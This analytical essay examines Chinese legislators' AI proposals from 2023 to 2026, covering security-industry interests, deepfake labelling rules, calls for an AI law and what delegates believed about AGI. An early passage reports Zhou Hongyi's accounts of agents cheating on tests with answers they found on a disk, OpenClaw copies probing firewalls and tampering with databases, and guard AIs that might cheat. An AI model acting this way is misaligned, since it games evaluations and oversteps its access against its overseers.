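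Zhou gave a fuller account in an October interview with the technology outlet TMTPost, *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全* (2026), where he called loss of control certain and unavoidable. When the interviewer asked whether he meant the same as the American companies that warned of harm to humanity, he said his meaning was slightly different. He described three ways AI goes wrong. Bad people may exploit it, which is not the AI's fault. It may hallucinate, because its calculations involve chance. He was most worried that it may do something harmful that it treats as a justified step towards its goal.

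The last of these comes from training. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, so it learns to complete them, and Zhou thinks that a strong enough goal overrides the moral instructions added later. In 360's own tests, an agent that found the answers stored elsewhere on a disk would use them to cheat. Zhou also said that when the agent software OpenClaw got into a company's internal network, some copies probed the firewall and others tried to manipulate databases. These actions were probably a means to some harmless end. None of this behavior requires consciousness. Zhou's thinking has changed since February 2023, when he expected danger from a self-aware ChatGPT, and his new argument is much better.

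But "certain" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because Zhou doubted that losing control of AI would have very serious results today. He compares it to losing control of an animal, which is dangerous if the animal is a tiger but not if it is a mouse. For the future, however, he described a scenario close to an existential threat, in which a country asks an AI to stop global warming and the AI comes to see humanity as one of the variables. This makes Yu's interpretation of the 2024 proposal seem more plausible, although Zhou may not have held these views in 2024.

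Zhou was also suspicious of the American companies. He said they boasted of models that escaped control to prove that they had reached AGI, and wanted regulation that would hold back their rivals, much as nuclear powers favour non-proliferation. But he thought the danger was real, and he rejected the view of some Chinese commentators that AI safety was an American trick to slow China down. Zhu Songchun, by contrast, had dismissed such warnings as "Oppenheimer-style marketing" that July.

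Zhou proposed a team of AI guards that would watch a company's agents and could stop them at any time. He said only other AIs could fight an AI that was out of control. But the guards might cheat at guarding, because they are also models with goals of their own, and Zhou believes that all of today's models tend to pursue their goals by any available means. The more ordinary parts of his plan are more reassuring, such as running agents in a sealed environment that people can shut down.

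### The sellers' interest

At almost every stage, the two men asked for something their companies could supply. The editor of Qi An Xin's magazine introduced the issue containing Qi's 2024 proposal under the headline "Now is the time to consider investing in 'AI + security'". The company published its report on AI threats during the session, then launched security assessments for AI and tools for detecting flaws in AI. On 20 March it began selling a new version of its AI security assistant. By the company's own figures, the assistant reviewed alerts more than 60 times as fast as a person and missed 5 percent as many.

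Zhou's requests follow his company's strategy even more closely. In March 2026 he asked the state for public agent platforms and priority purchasing of security agents. In October 2026 he told TMTPost that 360 had chosen to compete in agent platforms and AI security, not base models. 360 also had reason to hurry, since Zhou had predicted in another TMTPost piece that June that large-model makers would "mercilessly" wipe out traditional security companies.

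His evidence for the remedy is mostly about 360's products. The company's flaw-hunting system, released in June 2026, had found more than 10,000 flaws by September, including some in Windows and Office. That is impressive if true, but the total does not show how many flaws were serious or how many the software's owners have fixed.

Qi can be right about the danger even though he has a commercial interest in it. The Illinois researchers, who had no security products to sell to Chinese ministries, found much the same danger. People who spend their careers studying intruders are also likely to notice a new kind early. The commercial interest matters more in judging the remedies. Testing, sealed environments and clear limits on what an agent may do would be useful whoever supplied them, and some cost little. Subsidies for security companies and a reserved place on a purchasing list are useful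 mainly if the products work, and the state would need evidence of that from someone other than the seller.

It also helps to explain which dangers they emphasised. A security company can sell banks and power stations protection against hackers, but it has much less to offer against a future AI that nobody can control. Until 2026, neither man said much about uncontrollable AI in connection with the Two Sessions.

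### TC260's safety frameworks

When Zhou asked for standards and evaluations, China already had a first set. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity and the official body closest to these requests, had issued basic security requirements for generative AI services before the 2024 session opened. The requirements cover training data, models and providers' safeguards, and explain how providers should assess their own services.

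In September 2024 TC260 followed with a broader document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) summarises it as a set of people-centred principles and safety guidelines that call for cooperation among everyone involved. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use, a division close to Zhou's technical and content security. It also covers loss of control more explicitly than Zhou had in March, raising the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. TC260 placed this among the ethical risks, so China Daily's "ethics" and Yu's "human security" may well refer to the same category in Zhou's proposal.

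Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also added indirect effects of AI, such as effects on employment, and principles for trustworthy AI, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

The government issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. Wen explains that it covers agents and AI in physical machines more closely because agents' actions on a computer now have effects in the real world. It also calls for better management of open-source software and supply chains. Zhou and Qi had raised most of these subjects in March, though by then anyone who followed AI would have considered agents a priority.

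Wen does not mention loss of control in the interview, but Chinese officials were still interested in the issue. On 10 September, four days before the release, the headline of Concordia AI's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of using AI in biology.

The framework is voluntary, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when supervising products. A standards committee can create customers for Qi and Zhou this way, because a company that wants to show it meets the benchmark may pay an outside firm to test its AI. Qi An Xin has sold such assessments since March 2024. The committee cannot grant the subsidies Qi wants or put Zhou's security agents on a purchasing list.

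## Lei Jun and the calls for AI legislation, 2023–2026

Delegates asked for AI legislation at every session from 2023 to 2026. A standards committee can tell companies how to test a model, but creating a crime or deciding which ministry is in charge requires legislation. Some delegates wanted action against fake videos and voices, and the government issued rules on labelling AI-generated content during the 2025 session. Others wanted a general AI law, which China had still not passed as of July 2026.

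### The fake Lei Jun

During the National Day holiday in October 2024, videos spread in which an AI imitation of Xiaomi founder Lei Jun's voice complained about traffic jams, the holiday timetable and video games, sometimes with vulgar insults. According to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the videos were viewed more than 120 million times. Lei later spoke of eight days of abuse and described himself as "one of the primary victims" of such fakes, according to TMTPost's *Xiaomi CEO Calls for Legislation to Tackle AI Face-Swapping and Voice-Cloning Issues* (2025).

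On 4 March 2025 Xiaomi published the text of five proposals that Lei was taking to the NPC, including one on "AI face-swapping and voice imitation". Laoyaoba, a trade site, carries a copy. Lei's requests are therefore much easier to check than those of most delegates, although the version he filed may differ slightly from the company's release. Global Times' *NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance on AI deepfakes* (2025) calls the face-swapping proposal a motion, but the proposal's own title uses the word *jianyi* ("suggestion"), so it was probably a suggestion.

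Lei wrote that samples of faces and voices were easy to obtain, the tools needed little skill and the culprits were hard to find. People used the technology to exploit others' likenesses and personal information and to commit fraud, and they could damage a reputation so badly that it was difficult to repair. He thought teenagers and old people were the likeliest targets. These are all cases of people using AI to harm others, and Lei did not discuss AI systems that cause harm by themselves.

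Lei mainly asked for a single-issue law on face-swapping and voice imitation, or on another typical problem of this kind. It would set firm limits on permitted uses, improve the rules of evidence for victims who sue, and increase the criminal penalties for crimes committed with AI. Lei acknowledged that China already had rules on generative AI and on "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for media that AI has made or altered. But he considered these rules too low in legal rank, too general and too scattered, and the division of responsibility among several ministries unclear. Victims had to rely on separate articles about privacy, likeness and reputation in China's basic laws.

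He also wanted the state to help platforms develop technology to detect fakes. Platforms would improve their checks and handle complaints faster, schools would add ethics to their AI textbooks, and public campaigns would teach people to spot the flaws in fakes. Science and Technology Daily (2025) summarised the proposal on 7 March, mentioning the law and the detection technology but not the schools or the campaigns.

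Lei's other four proposals that year were closer to Xiaomi's business. He asked for policies that would allow mass production by 2026 of cars that can drive themselves on highways and in cities, with special insurance and national rules on liability. The same proposal included a useful safety measure, strict rules on terms such as "autonomous driving" to keep advertisements from misleading drivers. He also wanted shared standards for charging and in-car equipment, and subsidies for people who buy AI devices. Finally, he asked the government to reconsider the green number plates on electric cars, which he thought clashed with the paintwork.

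By comparison, the deepfake proposal would have given Xiaomi little to sell, and most of its costs would have fallen on social media and video platforms. Lei was open that his interest in it was personal. According to Taibo, his 2026 proposals covered humanoid robots in factories, road safety in the age of smart cars, technology for public welfare and the training of people with mixed skills. Taibo's list does not include deepfakes.

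### How the labels work

The labelling rules are dated 7 March 2025, three days after Xiaomi published Lei's proposals. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the rules with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. They took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a compulsory technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025).

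If someone uses an AI app to make a fake video of Lei Jun, the app must show a notice such as "AI-generated" on the opening frames for at least two seconds. The characters' height must be at least 5 percent of the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels in a vertical video 1,080 pixels wide. The app must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, giving the name or code of the service and a serial number for the video. For a sound clip, it can use a spoken notice or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

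When a user uploads the video, the platform must check for the hidden label. If it finds one, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user declares that they used AI, the platform must warn that the video may be AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must mark the video as suspected AI-generated content. Users must declare AI content they publish, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

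The labelling rules have gaps. Users may request a copy without a visible label if they accept responsibility for adding one before publication, and the service must then keep a record for at least six months. The rules encourage digital watermarks, which can be harder to remove than metadata, but do not require them, because the CAC thought they were still technically difficult and might be expensive. Fraudsters who run open-source models on their own computers have no reason to add labels. A lawyer quoted anonymously by Geopolitechs questioned whether platforms and regulators had reliable tools for recognising synthetic content.

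Labels also address only part of Lei's complaint. They help viewers who might mistake a fake for the real person, but viewers who know a clip is fake can still enjoy the insults and share them. The rules do not list forbidden uses of someone's face, change the rules of evidence or increase any criminal penalty. The regulators had no power to increase penalties, since only the legislature can define crimes and punishments in China. The CAC described the measures as a normative document that fills in the details of earlier rules, so they did not address Lei's criticism that the existing rules had low legal rank. The measures came closest to what he wanted on platforms, which now have to check for fakes.

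### Why three days prove nothing

The earlier dates make it very unlikely that the government made rules because Lei asked for them, though the March headlines alone could easily give that impression.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2024 | The CAC publishes draft labelling rules |
| Early October 2024 | The fake Lei Jun videos spread |
| 14 October 2024 | Public comment on the draft closes |
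| 28 February 2025 | The state issues the technical standard |
| 4 March 2025 | Xiaomi publishes Lei's proposals |
| 7 March 2025 | Date of the final labelling rules |

Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024) gives the dates of the draft and the comment period. The draft came out nearly six months before Lei's proposal and about two weeks before the videos that made him a famous victim. Lei knew about the draft, because his proposal mentions that the public consultation had ended.

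Lei might still have had a smaller effect. The CAC's announcement, reproduced on zgm.cn, said there had been wide public calls for faster special legislation, stronger technical supervision and more responsibility for platforms. All three resemble his requests. But the CAC credited no delegate, and in its answers to reporters it attributed the measures to research, public consultation and several rounds of technical trials. Someone who wrote to the regulator about the fake videos before 14 October 2024 had a better chance of changing the text than a deputy who raised the issue after the state had issued the technical standard.

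The rules more closely resemble a request from another deputy, Li Dongsheng, chairman of the electronics company TCL. He wanted platforms to make users label deepfake videos and audio when they publish them, according to Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025). The final rules require almost exactly this, but Li's request appeared on 3 March, after the technical standard. Since his proposal was already in a public draft, it had a good chance of being adopted whether or not anyone in the ministry read his request.

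### Who asked for an AI law

In 2023 the best-known requests did not call for a general AI law. Kou Gang, the professor who wanted a national computing network, asked the government to revise internet laws faster and set legal red lines for general foundation models and generative AI. In ChinaTalk's translation, he worried about leaks of personal data and trade secrets, false information and copyright infringement. He also wanted platforms to monitor AI content. Lian Yuming, a CPPCC member and head of an urban development institute in Beijing, asked for faster legislation on data rights and for clearer provisions or guiding cases that courts could apply. He told people not to worry about AI replacing humans, because humans would invent something greater to balance ChatGPT.

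Some NPC deputies went further that year and submitted a motion for an Artificial Intelligence Law. It was one of 271 motions at the session, according to NPC Observer's *Update on Legislative Proposals Introduced by NPC Delegates in 2023* (2024). The NPC's committee for education, science, culture and public health handled it. In 2024, Liu Qingfeng's nine measures included drafting laws on AGI faster.

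More delegates took up the subject in 2025, and they disagreed about what kind of legislation was needed. Li Jinghong, a Tsinghua University professor and CPPCC member, planned to propose an AI Promotion Law. He thought public hostility to self-driving taxis, fears about jobs and illegal uses of AI were holding the industry back. His law would promote the use of AI, innovation, training and international cooperation, and protect employment and intellectual property. Lü Hongbing, a lawyer and CPPCC member, preferred administrative regulations, which the State Council can issue without a vote in the legislature. He argued that lawmaking was too slow for AI and that officials should start with the matters that most concerned the public.

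Others wanted legislation on particular harms. After the January 2025 earthquake in Tibet, a fake picture of a boy buried in rubble circulated, and Enzat Tohti, a CPPCC member from Xinjiang, then asked for quick legislation on AI-generated content. *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025) reports that Wu Yiqin, a deputy head of the China Writers Association, wanted copyright standards for AI, and that Zhong Zheng, an executive at the appliance maker Midea, wanted better laws against fake content.

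That year, a group of deputies also submitted a motion for a comprehensive AI law, which the NPC publicised in June. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence law* lists state funding and favourable financial policies among its aims. According to BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, the sponsors wanted a unified framework to help China become a leading AI power. The NPC had not adopted the motion, although BABL AI's headline attributes the proposal to it. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* describes the AI law as a recurring proposal and reports no meaningful news of it in the committees' year-end reports.

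In March 2026, Nick Chan Hiu-fung, a Hong Kong lawyer and NPC deputy, argued in China Daily for AI legislation. That year, Liu Qingfeng asked for rules on only one type of product, AI health assistants.

In press reports and the NPC's summaries, none of these delegates asked for legal duties specific to the most capable models or for rules to prevent loss of control. Kou came closest, because his red lines would have applied to foundation models, but the dangers he named could come from any careless database operator or publisher. Zhou Hongyi raised the control of strong AI in 2024, but he asked for standards and evaluations rather than a law. The motions' sponsors may have written more on the subject than the summaries show, though the stated aims of the 2025 motion suggest that their main interest was industrial growth.

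### The law's official status

The government initially appeared to agree with the delegates. In June 2023, the State Council included a draft Artificial Intelligence Law in its legislative plan for the year, to be prepared for the NPC Standing Committee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*. The draft did not reach the Standing Committee that year.

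In March 2024 the Standing Committee's annual report did not include plans to work on the AI law, as AI Safety in China noted at the time. Two months later the State Council put the draft on its own legislative list again. The two documents are consistent because the State Council can prepare a bill for years before the Standing Committee has anything to discuss. Officials also remained interested in the law. Wang Hongyu, who directs the research office of the Standing Committee's legislative affairs commission, gave a speech on it at a Beijing conference later in 2024, according to Geopolitechs.

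In its report a year later, the Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* concluded that a general law appeared distant. According to China Daily, the committee also planned to deliberate on 34 bills in 2025 and listed AI, the digital economy and big data as fields for further research. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should speed up its laws, regulations and ethical guidelines for AI. This gave officials a reason to act, but they could follow his instruction by issuing small regulations instead of one large law.

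The first change to a national law came in October 2025, when the Standing Committee amended the existing Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and security supervision. It brings AI safety into national law but sets no specific duties for developers, such as what they must test before releasing a model. In March 2026 the Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao (2026), summarized the amendment in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* as covering legal accountability, data security and personal information, without mentioning AI.

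His report again promised research on AI legislation. The State Council and the Standing Committee used stronger language in their legislative plans for the year, published on 11 May 2026. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) quotes both plans. The State Council wanted to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee told the bodies concerned to speed up research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed.

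This was a smaller advance on "legislative research" than it seems. In 2023 the State Council named a specific law, but in 2026 it used a vaguer phrase and listed separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and other matters alongside it. The Standing Committee placed AI among its preparatory projects, which have no fixed date for review. BABL AI had reported the same status for 2025.

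The courts may settle some questions sooner. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that at the 2026 session the Supreme People's Court announced faster work on AI legislation and planned more judicial policies on hard questions, such as whether companies may train models on copyrighted material. The court cannot pass a general AI law, but it can use these policies to guide judges in applying existing laws.

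### The scholars' drafts

Delegates and two groups of legal scholars both offered ideas for the law. The scholars wrote complete drafts, which a ministry could copy from far more easily than from a delegate's few pages of requests.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, published the first in August 2023, two months after the State Council announced its plan. DigiChina published an English version, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The team proposed a new government agency to oversee AI and a "negative list" of risky uses for which companies would need advance approval.

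The other group, under Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, presented its draft on 16 March 2024, five days after that year's session closed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* describes it as more favourable to development. The draft has 96 articles but no negative list and no new agency, and it exempts free, open-source models. But Zhang's group proposed stricter rules for powerful models than any delegate had. Developers would have to register "critical AI systems" with the government and test them every year for safety and security. These systems include foundation models above a size or level of use that the draft does not specify.

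Zhang's group defined AGI as a system with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in several fields. The definition makes no comparison to human intelligence. It is close to the weaker sense of the term and would cover many models already on sale. Their developers would have to ensure safety through value alignment and report regular reviews to the government. The draft gives regulators little guidance on the harder question of how a developer would prove that a model's values were aligned.

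The CASS team published a second version in April 2024 and a third in March 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that the third kept the licensing system and added protection for whistleblowers, including employees who report major dangers or falsified security tests. Companies could not punish them, and government departments would have to open channels for their reports. These protections could matter a great deal for frontier models, because outsiders seldom see what happens before a release. The team also made concessions to industry, such as letting developers of open-source models train on copyrighted material from the internet unless its creators opted out.

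Neither text is an official draft. CASS is an influential adviser, and Zhang knew enough about the labelling rules to describe what their drafters had focused on, but nobody outside the government can tell which passages, if any, officials have borrowed. The scholars did at least write draft legal articles that others could criticise. Among the delegates, only those who sponsored a motion might have done the same.

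### One law or many rules

The absence of an AI law creates extra work for regulators. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out that the drafters had to base the rules on other laws because China had no statute on AI. The rules cite at least eight laws and regulations, from the Civil Code to a regulation protecting children online. A general law could provide one basis for all such rules, define the terms once and specify which ministry has final authority.

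A law could also impose heavier penalties than a ministry can, which was Lei's point about legal rank. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that legislation should concentrate on the overall framework, naming the values that everyone in the industry must respect and dividing decisions among the authorities, while leaving companies some room to experiment.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, argues in the same article that China should first deal with urgent problems through small, separate pieces of legislation that can be passed quickly, and write a unified law later, when it has more experience. AI in a hospital and AI in a video app raise different problems, and a law covering both might contain little except principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local experiments would show which rules worked. Zhi belongs to the same institute as the team behind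 the CASS model law, so scholars there differ on how soon China needs such a law.

The labelling rules support Zhi's argument about speed. They went from public draft to enforcement in less than a year, while the general law had been on official lists for three years by the time he spoke. Regulators also use this argument outside AI. Changhao reports that when deputies asked in 2025 for a law on drones and other low-flying aircraft, the ministries agreed in principle but preferred lower-level rules for urgent needs.

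However, Zhi's conditions for a unified law weaken his case because they could justify waiting indefinitely. He wants legislators first to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well existing regulation works, but the technology changes every few months. He also accepts part of the opposing case, since he wants to move security assessments and algorithm registration from ministry rules into higher-ranking law, which would also divide liability clearly between developers, providers and users.

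For frontier models, the content of legislation matters more than whether it takes the form of one law or many rules. A general law could consist of subsidies and lofty principles, like much of what delegates requested, while a short regulation could require the developers of the largest models to test for loss of control, a danger that TC260 covers only in its voluntary framework. But rules organised by application are likely to miss this danger, because it comes from a model's general capabilities, and the same model may answer patients' questions in one product and write software in another.

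## What the proposals show about belief in AGI and concern about safety

The delegates who asked for AI laws mostly wanted protection against fraud or support for industry. Few of them mentioned AGI, and hardly any raised the worry that people might lose control of it. It is hard to tell from this what they believe, because a delegate may use a proposal to express a sincere opinion, ask for money, or repeat what the leadership has recently said. These motives would lead to different proposals, so the cases offer some help in telling them apart.

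### Six cases compared

| Author and year | Use of "AGI" | Timescale | Reason given | Harm feared | Remedy asked | Author's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun, 2023 | Strong sense | Competition over 10 to 20 years | Strategic lead over other countries | Falling further behind the US | State programme like the one for the atomic bomb | Runs an AGI institute |
| Zhang Yunquan, 2024 | Asks for a "sovereign-level" model instead | A short "window of opportunity" | Military, political and economic strength | Foreign sanctions | National team and pooled computing power | Supercomputing researcher |
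| Liu Qingfeng, 2024 | Weak sense | Five years of state projects | Rivalry with the US | Dependence on foreign technology | National AGI plan | Sells a model trained on Chinese chips |
| Zhou Hongyi, 2024 | Weak sense for current models; "strong AI" for one category of risk | None | "National destiny" and safe development | Faulty models, misuse, doubts about control | Standards, tests, support for firms with AI and security skills | Sells AI security |
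| Qi Xiangdong, 2024 | Not reported | None | National security | More numerous and more skilful attackers | Subsidies for "AI + security" | Sells AI security |
| Lei Jun, 2025 | Not used | Already happening | Personal rights and public trust | Fraud and abuse with fake faces and voices | Single-issue law | Victim of fakes; little for Xiaomi to sell |

Only Zhu used AGI to mean a machine with goals of its own, and he gave a period for the competition but didn't say when such a machine would arrive. Nobody in the table predicted when human-level AI would arrive, although someone who expected it within a few years would have had good reason to tell the government.

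The proposals mostly describe harms caused by people or governments, such as a foreign government cutting off chip supplies or a criminal using a chatbot. Only Zhou raised a danger from AI itself, but his remedies mainly addressed misuse.

### Sincere belief

Belief is easiest to recognise when people give something up for it or express it when they aren't addressing the government. Zhu's belief in AGI seems sincere by this standard. He founded his institute two years before ChatGPT was released, and he has since told an industry devoted to language models that they will never become AGI.

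His proposals changed more than his views did. Yao, Zhao and Huang (2025) report in *AI in spotlight at China's "two sessions"* that he planned to ask for support for AI specialists that year, because universities had rushed to open AI institutes and could not find enough deans and qualified teachers. This is a much smaller request than a new Two Bombs, One Satellite program. It is consistent with his remark a year earlier that talent was the key to winning the AGI race, and it also suits his institute, which trains students jointly with universities.

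Liu's belief in AGI is harder to judge. In 2024, when most delegates were talking about factories, he called AGI a "must-win" in the rivalry with the United States, in Yu's translation, which took some independence. Two years later he told the China Securities Journal that AI would become everyone's assistant, with hardware in glasses, watches, desk lamps and a robot that meets its owner at the door. The newspaper's account of his 2026 proposals includes no AGI plan. Perhaps he thought the government had adopted enough of it, or he may always have wanted support for large models and used AGI as a convenient name for them in 2024.

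Zhou brought up AGI in 2025 to support his request for lenient regulation. He told Ma and colleagues that hallucinations were extremely important for achieving AGI. He may well believe this, but the claim also suited his company, which sold chatbots.

People who believe in AGI do not always fear it. Zhu, the most committed believer of the six, dismisses much of the talk of danger as marketing. By October 2026 Zhou considered loss of control certain, though his company had left building base models to others. Zhu's sincerity is evidence about only one computer scientist, and a claim about "the Chinese elite" would also need evidence about the officials who read the proposals and set the budgets.

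### Bids for funds and contracts

A proposal that is mainly a bid for money is likely to offer a remedy that suits the author's organisation more closely than the problem requires. Zhou's 2024 proposal is a good example. He told China Electronics News that large-model companies did not understand security and most security companies could not do serious research on large models, so the state should give special support to companies with both skills. His diagnosis may have been accurate, but requiring both skills also ruled out most of 360's competitors.

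Ma and colleagues report that a year later he wanted an alliance for large-model security, led by companies that already had a complete "security + AI" product. Members would test products among themselves and then promote them to the wider market.

Deng Zhonghan, a chip designer and CPPCC member, told the China Securities Journal in March 2026 that whoever solved AI's problems with power consumption and hallucinations could dominate the age of AI. His team was developing a processor modelled on human cognition that was meant to solve both. He also warned that a machine that picks the statistically most likely answer may be fatally wrong in a critical task, and he asked whether it could ever take full responsibility for its work.

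Deng's case shows why motives are difficult to separate. A chip designer is likely to notice the faults of chips first, and the CPPCC chooses members partly to hear from their professions. A proposal that would cost a delegate's own company money or help a rival would be better evidence. None of the six delegates clearly made one, although Lei's proposal for a deepfake law comes close because it offered Xiaomi little.

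Some less famous delegates are also exceptions. China Electronics News reports that Jiang Haoran, chairman of a financial-technology company, asked in 2026 for wider use of self-driving vehicles. These have no obvious connection with his business. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that Miao Wei, a former industry minister who sits on the CPPCC's standing committee, wrote a long article in People's Daily that March calling for several departments to set up a joint emergency mechanism for AI, with regular drills. A former official has less to gain from such drills than a company that could sell the software for them.

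The desire for funds therefore explains quite well the remedies that most of the famous executives proposed. It explains their choice of words less well, since a chip subsidy is worth the same whether the applicant calls the goal AGI, sovereign AI or something else.

### The leadership's vocabulary

In 2024, delegates from unrelated trades adopted Xi's phrase "new quality productive forces" soon after the leadership did, as would be expected if delegates repeat the leadership's vocabulary. Eight of the eleven delegates in a China Electronics News survey on 5 March used the phrase, applying it to subjects including AI chips, private companies, Chinese software, vocational training, the digital economy and state-owned companies. The newspaper had chosen the phrase as its theme, so it may have prompted some of them to use it.

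The chairman of Kylin Software, which makes operating systems, called AI a "typical representative" of the new forces. Five days later, Zhu described AGI in almost the same words. The label also fitted vocational training, so it would be unwise to conclude much about AGI from it.

A proposal can present an old request under a new slogan. In the same survey, Qi explained how private companies could develop new quality productive forces. Three of his five proposals in 2023 had already been about private companies. According to Yu, Liu thought the AI+ initiative should include the pursuit of AGI.

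Some proposals ask for what official policy already calls for. At the 2026 session Ma Yide, an NPC deputy, proposed a system for assessing AI's effects on employment. China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* notes that the Party's Central Committee had called for better assessments of this kind in October 2025, and that in January the labour ministry had promised documents on AI and jobs. Ma's proposal may still have been useful, because somebody has to work out the details of a general instruction.

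Zhu's 2023 proposal does not fit this explanation. He was responding to ChatGPT, and he asked for an AGI programme seven weeks before the Politburo mentioned AGI, so he cannot have been repeating its statement. He did, however, invoke the prestige of Two Bombs, One Satellite.

In other years too, delegates may have picked up their vocabulary from new products. Beijing Review (2026) notes that enthusiasm for the agent software OpenClaw coincided with the 2026 session, much as DeepSeek's success dominated the same weeks of 2025. Yao and colleagues report that China's chief securities regulator joked in March 2025 that anyone who failed to mention DeepSeek would seem behind the times. The premier and the news both discussed agents in 2026, so delegates who raised the topic may have been following either one.

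### Less talk of AGI, more of control

In ChinaTalk's survey of the 2024 session, Yu found that enthusiasm for AGI had fallen since 2023, when some delegates "cheered for an AGI moonshot". In 2024, most saw AGI as a distant goal, detached from China's economic reality, and only a handful mentioned research on it. Delegates were also less keen to fund basic software in the short term, and preferred to discuss industry, computing power and infrastructure.

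Shanghai Daily's *Policymakers make AI development proposals at Two Sessions* supports this account, grouping the 2024 proposals under talent, industrial applications, smart driving and AI security.

The fall was probably real, but it is hard to measure because Yu names nine delegates and does not count proposals. In the best-known proposals, only Zhu asked for a state programme in the name of AGI in 2023, and only Liu did in 2024. The term was still in use, however. He Han, an executive at a digital-technology company, told China Electronics News that universities should develop AGI as a subject to train people who understood both an industry and large models. He Han was using AGI in its weak sense, as a near-synonym for the models already on sale.

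By 2025 the surveys had even less on AGI. Xinhua's *'AI Plus' discussions add futuristic vibes to political gatherings* (2025) describes delegates looking forward to "AI plus everything". The chairman of the appliance maker Haier told manufacturers to embrace AI or become obsolete, the head of the carmaker XPeng expected faster progress on driverless cars, and an epidemiologist wanted AI in small clinics. Yicai's *Experts Hail 'AI Plus' Potential, Call for Clearer Policies* adds an energy company chairman who wanted to combine "AI Plus" with "Energy Plus". In a Global Times survey, a surgeon insisted on accuracy in medical AI, and an opera performer feared for traditional culture. Zhou's remark about hallucinations was an exception.

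At the 2026 session, the subjects were even more practical. MLex (2026) expected proposals on data gaps, smart manufacturing, robots and the commercial prospects of agents. The computer scientist Gao Wen told the China Securities Journal that companies making surgical robots were already earning good profits.

Wang Jian, a CPPCC member who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business, described this outlook more fully in China Daily's *China's AI development strategy focuses on societal impact and economic growth* (2026). He said that China's approach went beyond the technology and its uses to include AI's role in developing society. He quoted the draft Government Work Report on helping people find jobs and start businesses as AI develops. He compared AI with paper and electricity, which had led to many new products and kinds of work. He said that jobs and growth would in turn help the technology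 advance.

Wang took his theme from an official document but added his own theory of how technology spreads. In his comparison, AI is a tool for creative people. The comparison hardly allows for Zhu's kind of AGI, which would find its own tasks and might also do the new jobs.

Delegates talked about AGI less as the models improved, which suggests that they did not increasingly expect human-level AI. It does not prove that their belief in AGI declined, because they also had other reasons to mention it less. AGI in the weak sense had already arrived, and delegates have no reason to request something the country already has. Xinhua reported that China had nearly 200 registered generative models by 2024, with more than 600 million registered users. DeepSeek's success also made an emergency programme to catch up seem less necessary.

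Concern about losing control of AI became more common over the same period. In March 2026 Qi warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities and wide permissions could escape human control, according to AI Safety in China. Before that, he had talked mostly about hackers. He still wanted to use AI for cyber defence, as did Zhou and a China Telecom executive who warned of fraud with cloned voices. By then the subject was also officially acceptable, and the industry minister told reporters at the session that AI must "remain under the control of people".

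### Five interviews in People's Daily

In September 2026 People's Daily interviewed five CPPCC members about AI, including Zhou and Zhang, and none of them mentioned AGI. The newspaper asked about industrial uses, risks and sharing the benefits, so AGI was not an obvious topic. But its first question cited the Five-Year Plan, which includes a twelve-character commitment to explore paths to AGI. The delegates seem to have followed the government's main themes without picking up every official term.

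Xu Lijin, the chairman of a robotics group, wanted research on robots' perception, operating systems and chips. Cheng Kai, who heads the national disabled persons' federation, wanted subsidies for assistive devices and wanted disabled people to help design them. Both spoke for their own fields, as members are supposed to do.

Xu Xiaolan, a senior figure in one of China's minor parties, proposed the broadest safety programme. She asked for red lines on the use of AI, ethical review before development starts, and standards for entering and leaving the market. She also wanted monitoring platforms to detect altered data, malicious content and "algorithms out of control", a phrase that could refer to an advanced AI that resists its operators or to a faulty program in a bank.

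Zhang's position had changed the most since 2024, when he called for a national team. He now said that AI should not belong to a few countries, and he thought the main question was how people could steer machines, no longer whether machines could think. Xi had asked at a Shanghai conference in July how humans should live with machines that begin to think, the state broadcaster CCTV reported. A question in the interviews' introduction, about how AI could become a "powerful positive force" for human well-being, also used a phrase from that speech (Xinhua, 2026). Zhang listed what China was offering other countries, including 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system, and requested nothing for supercomputing. Of all the delegates' statements, his is probably the clearest case of repeating the leadership's words.

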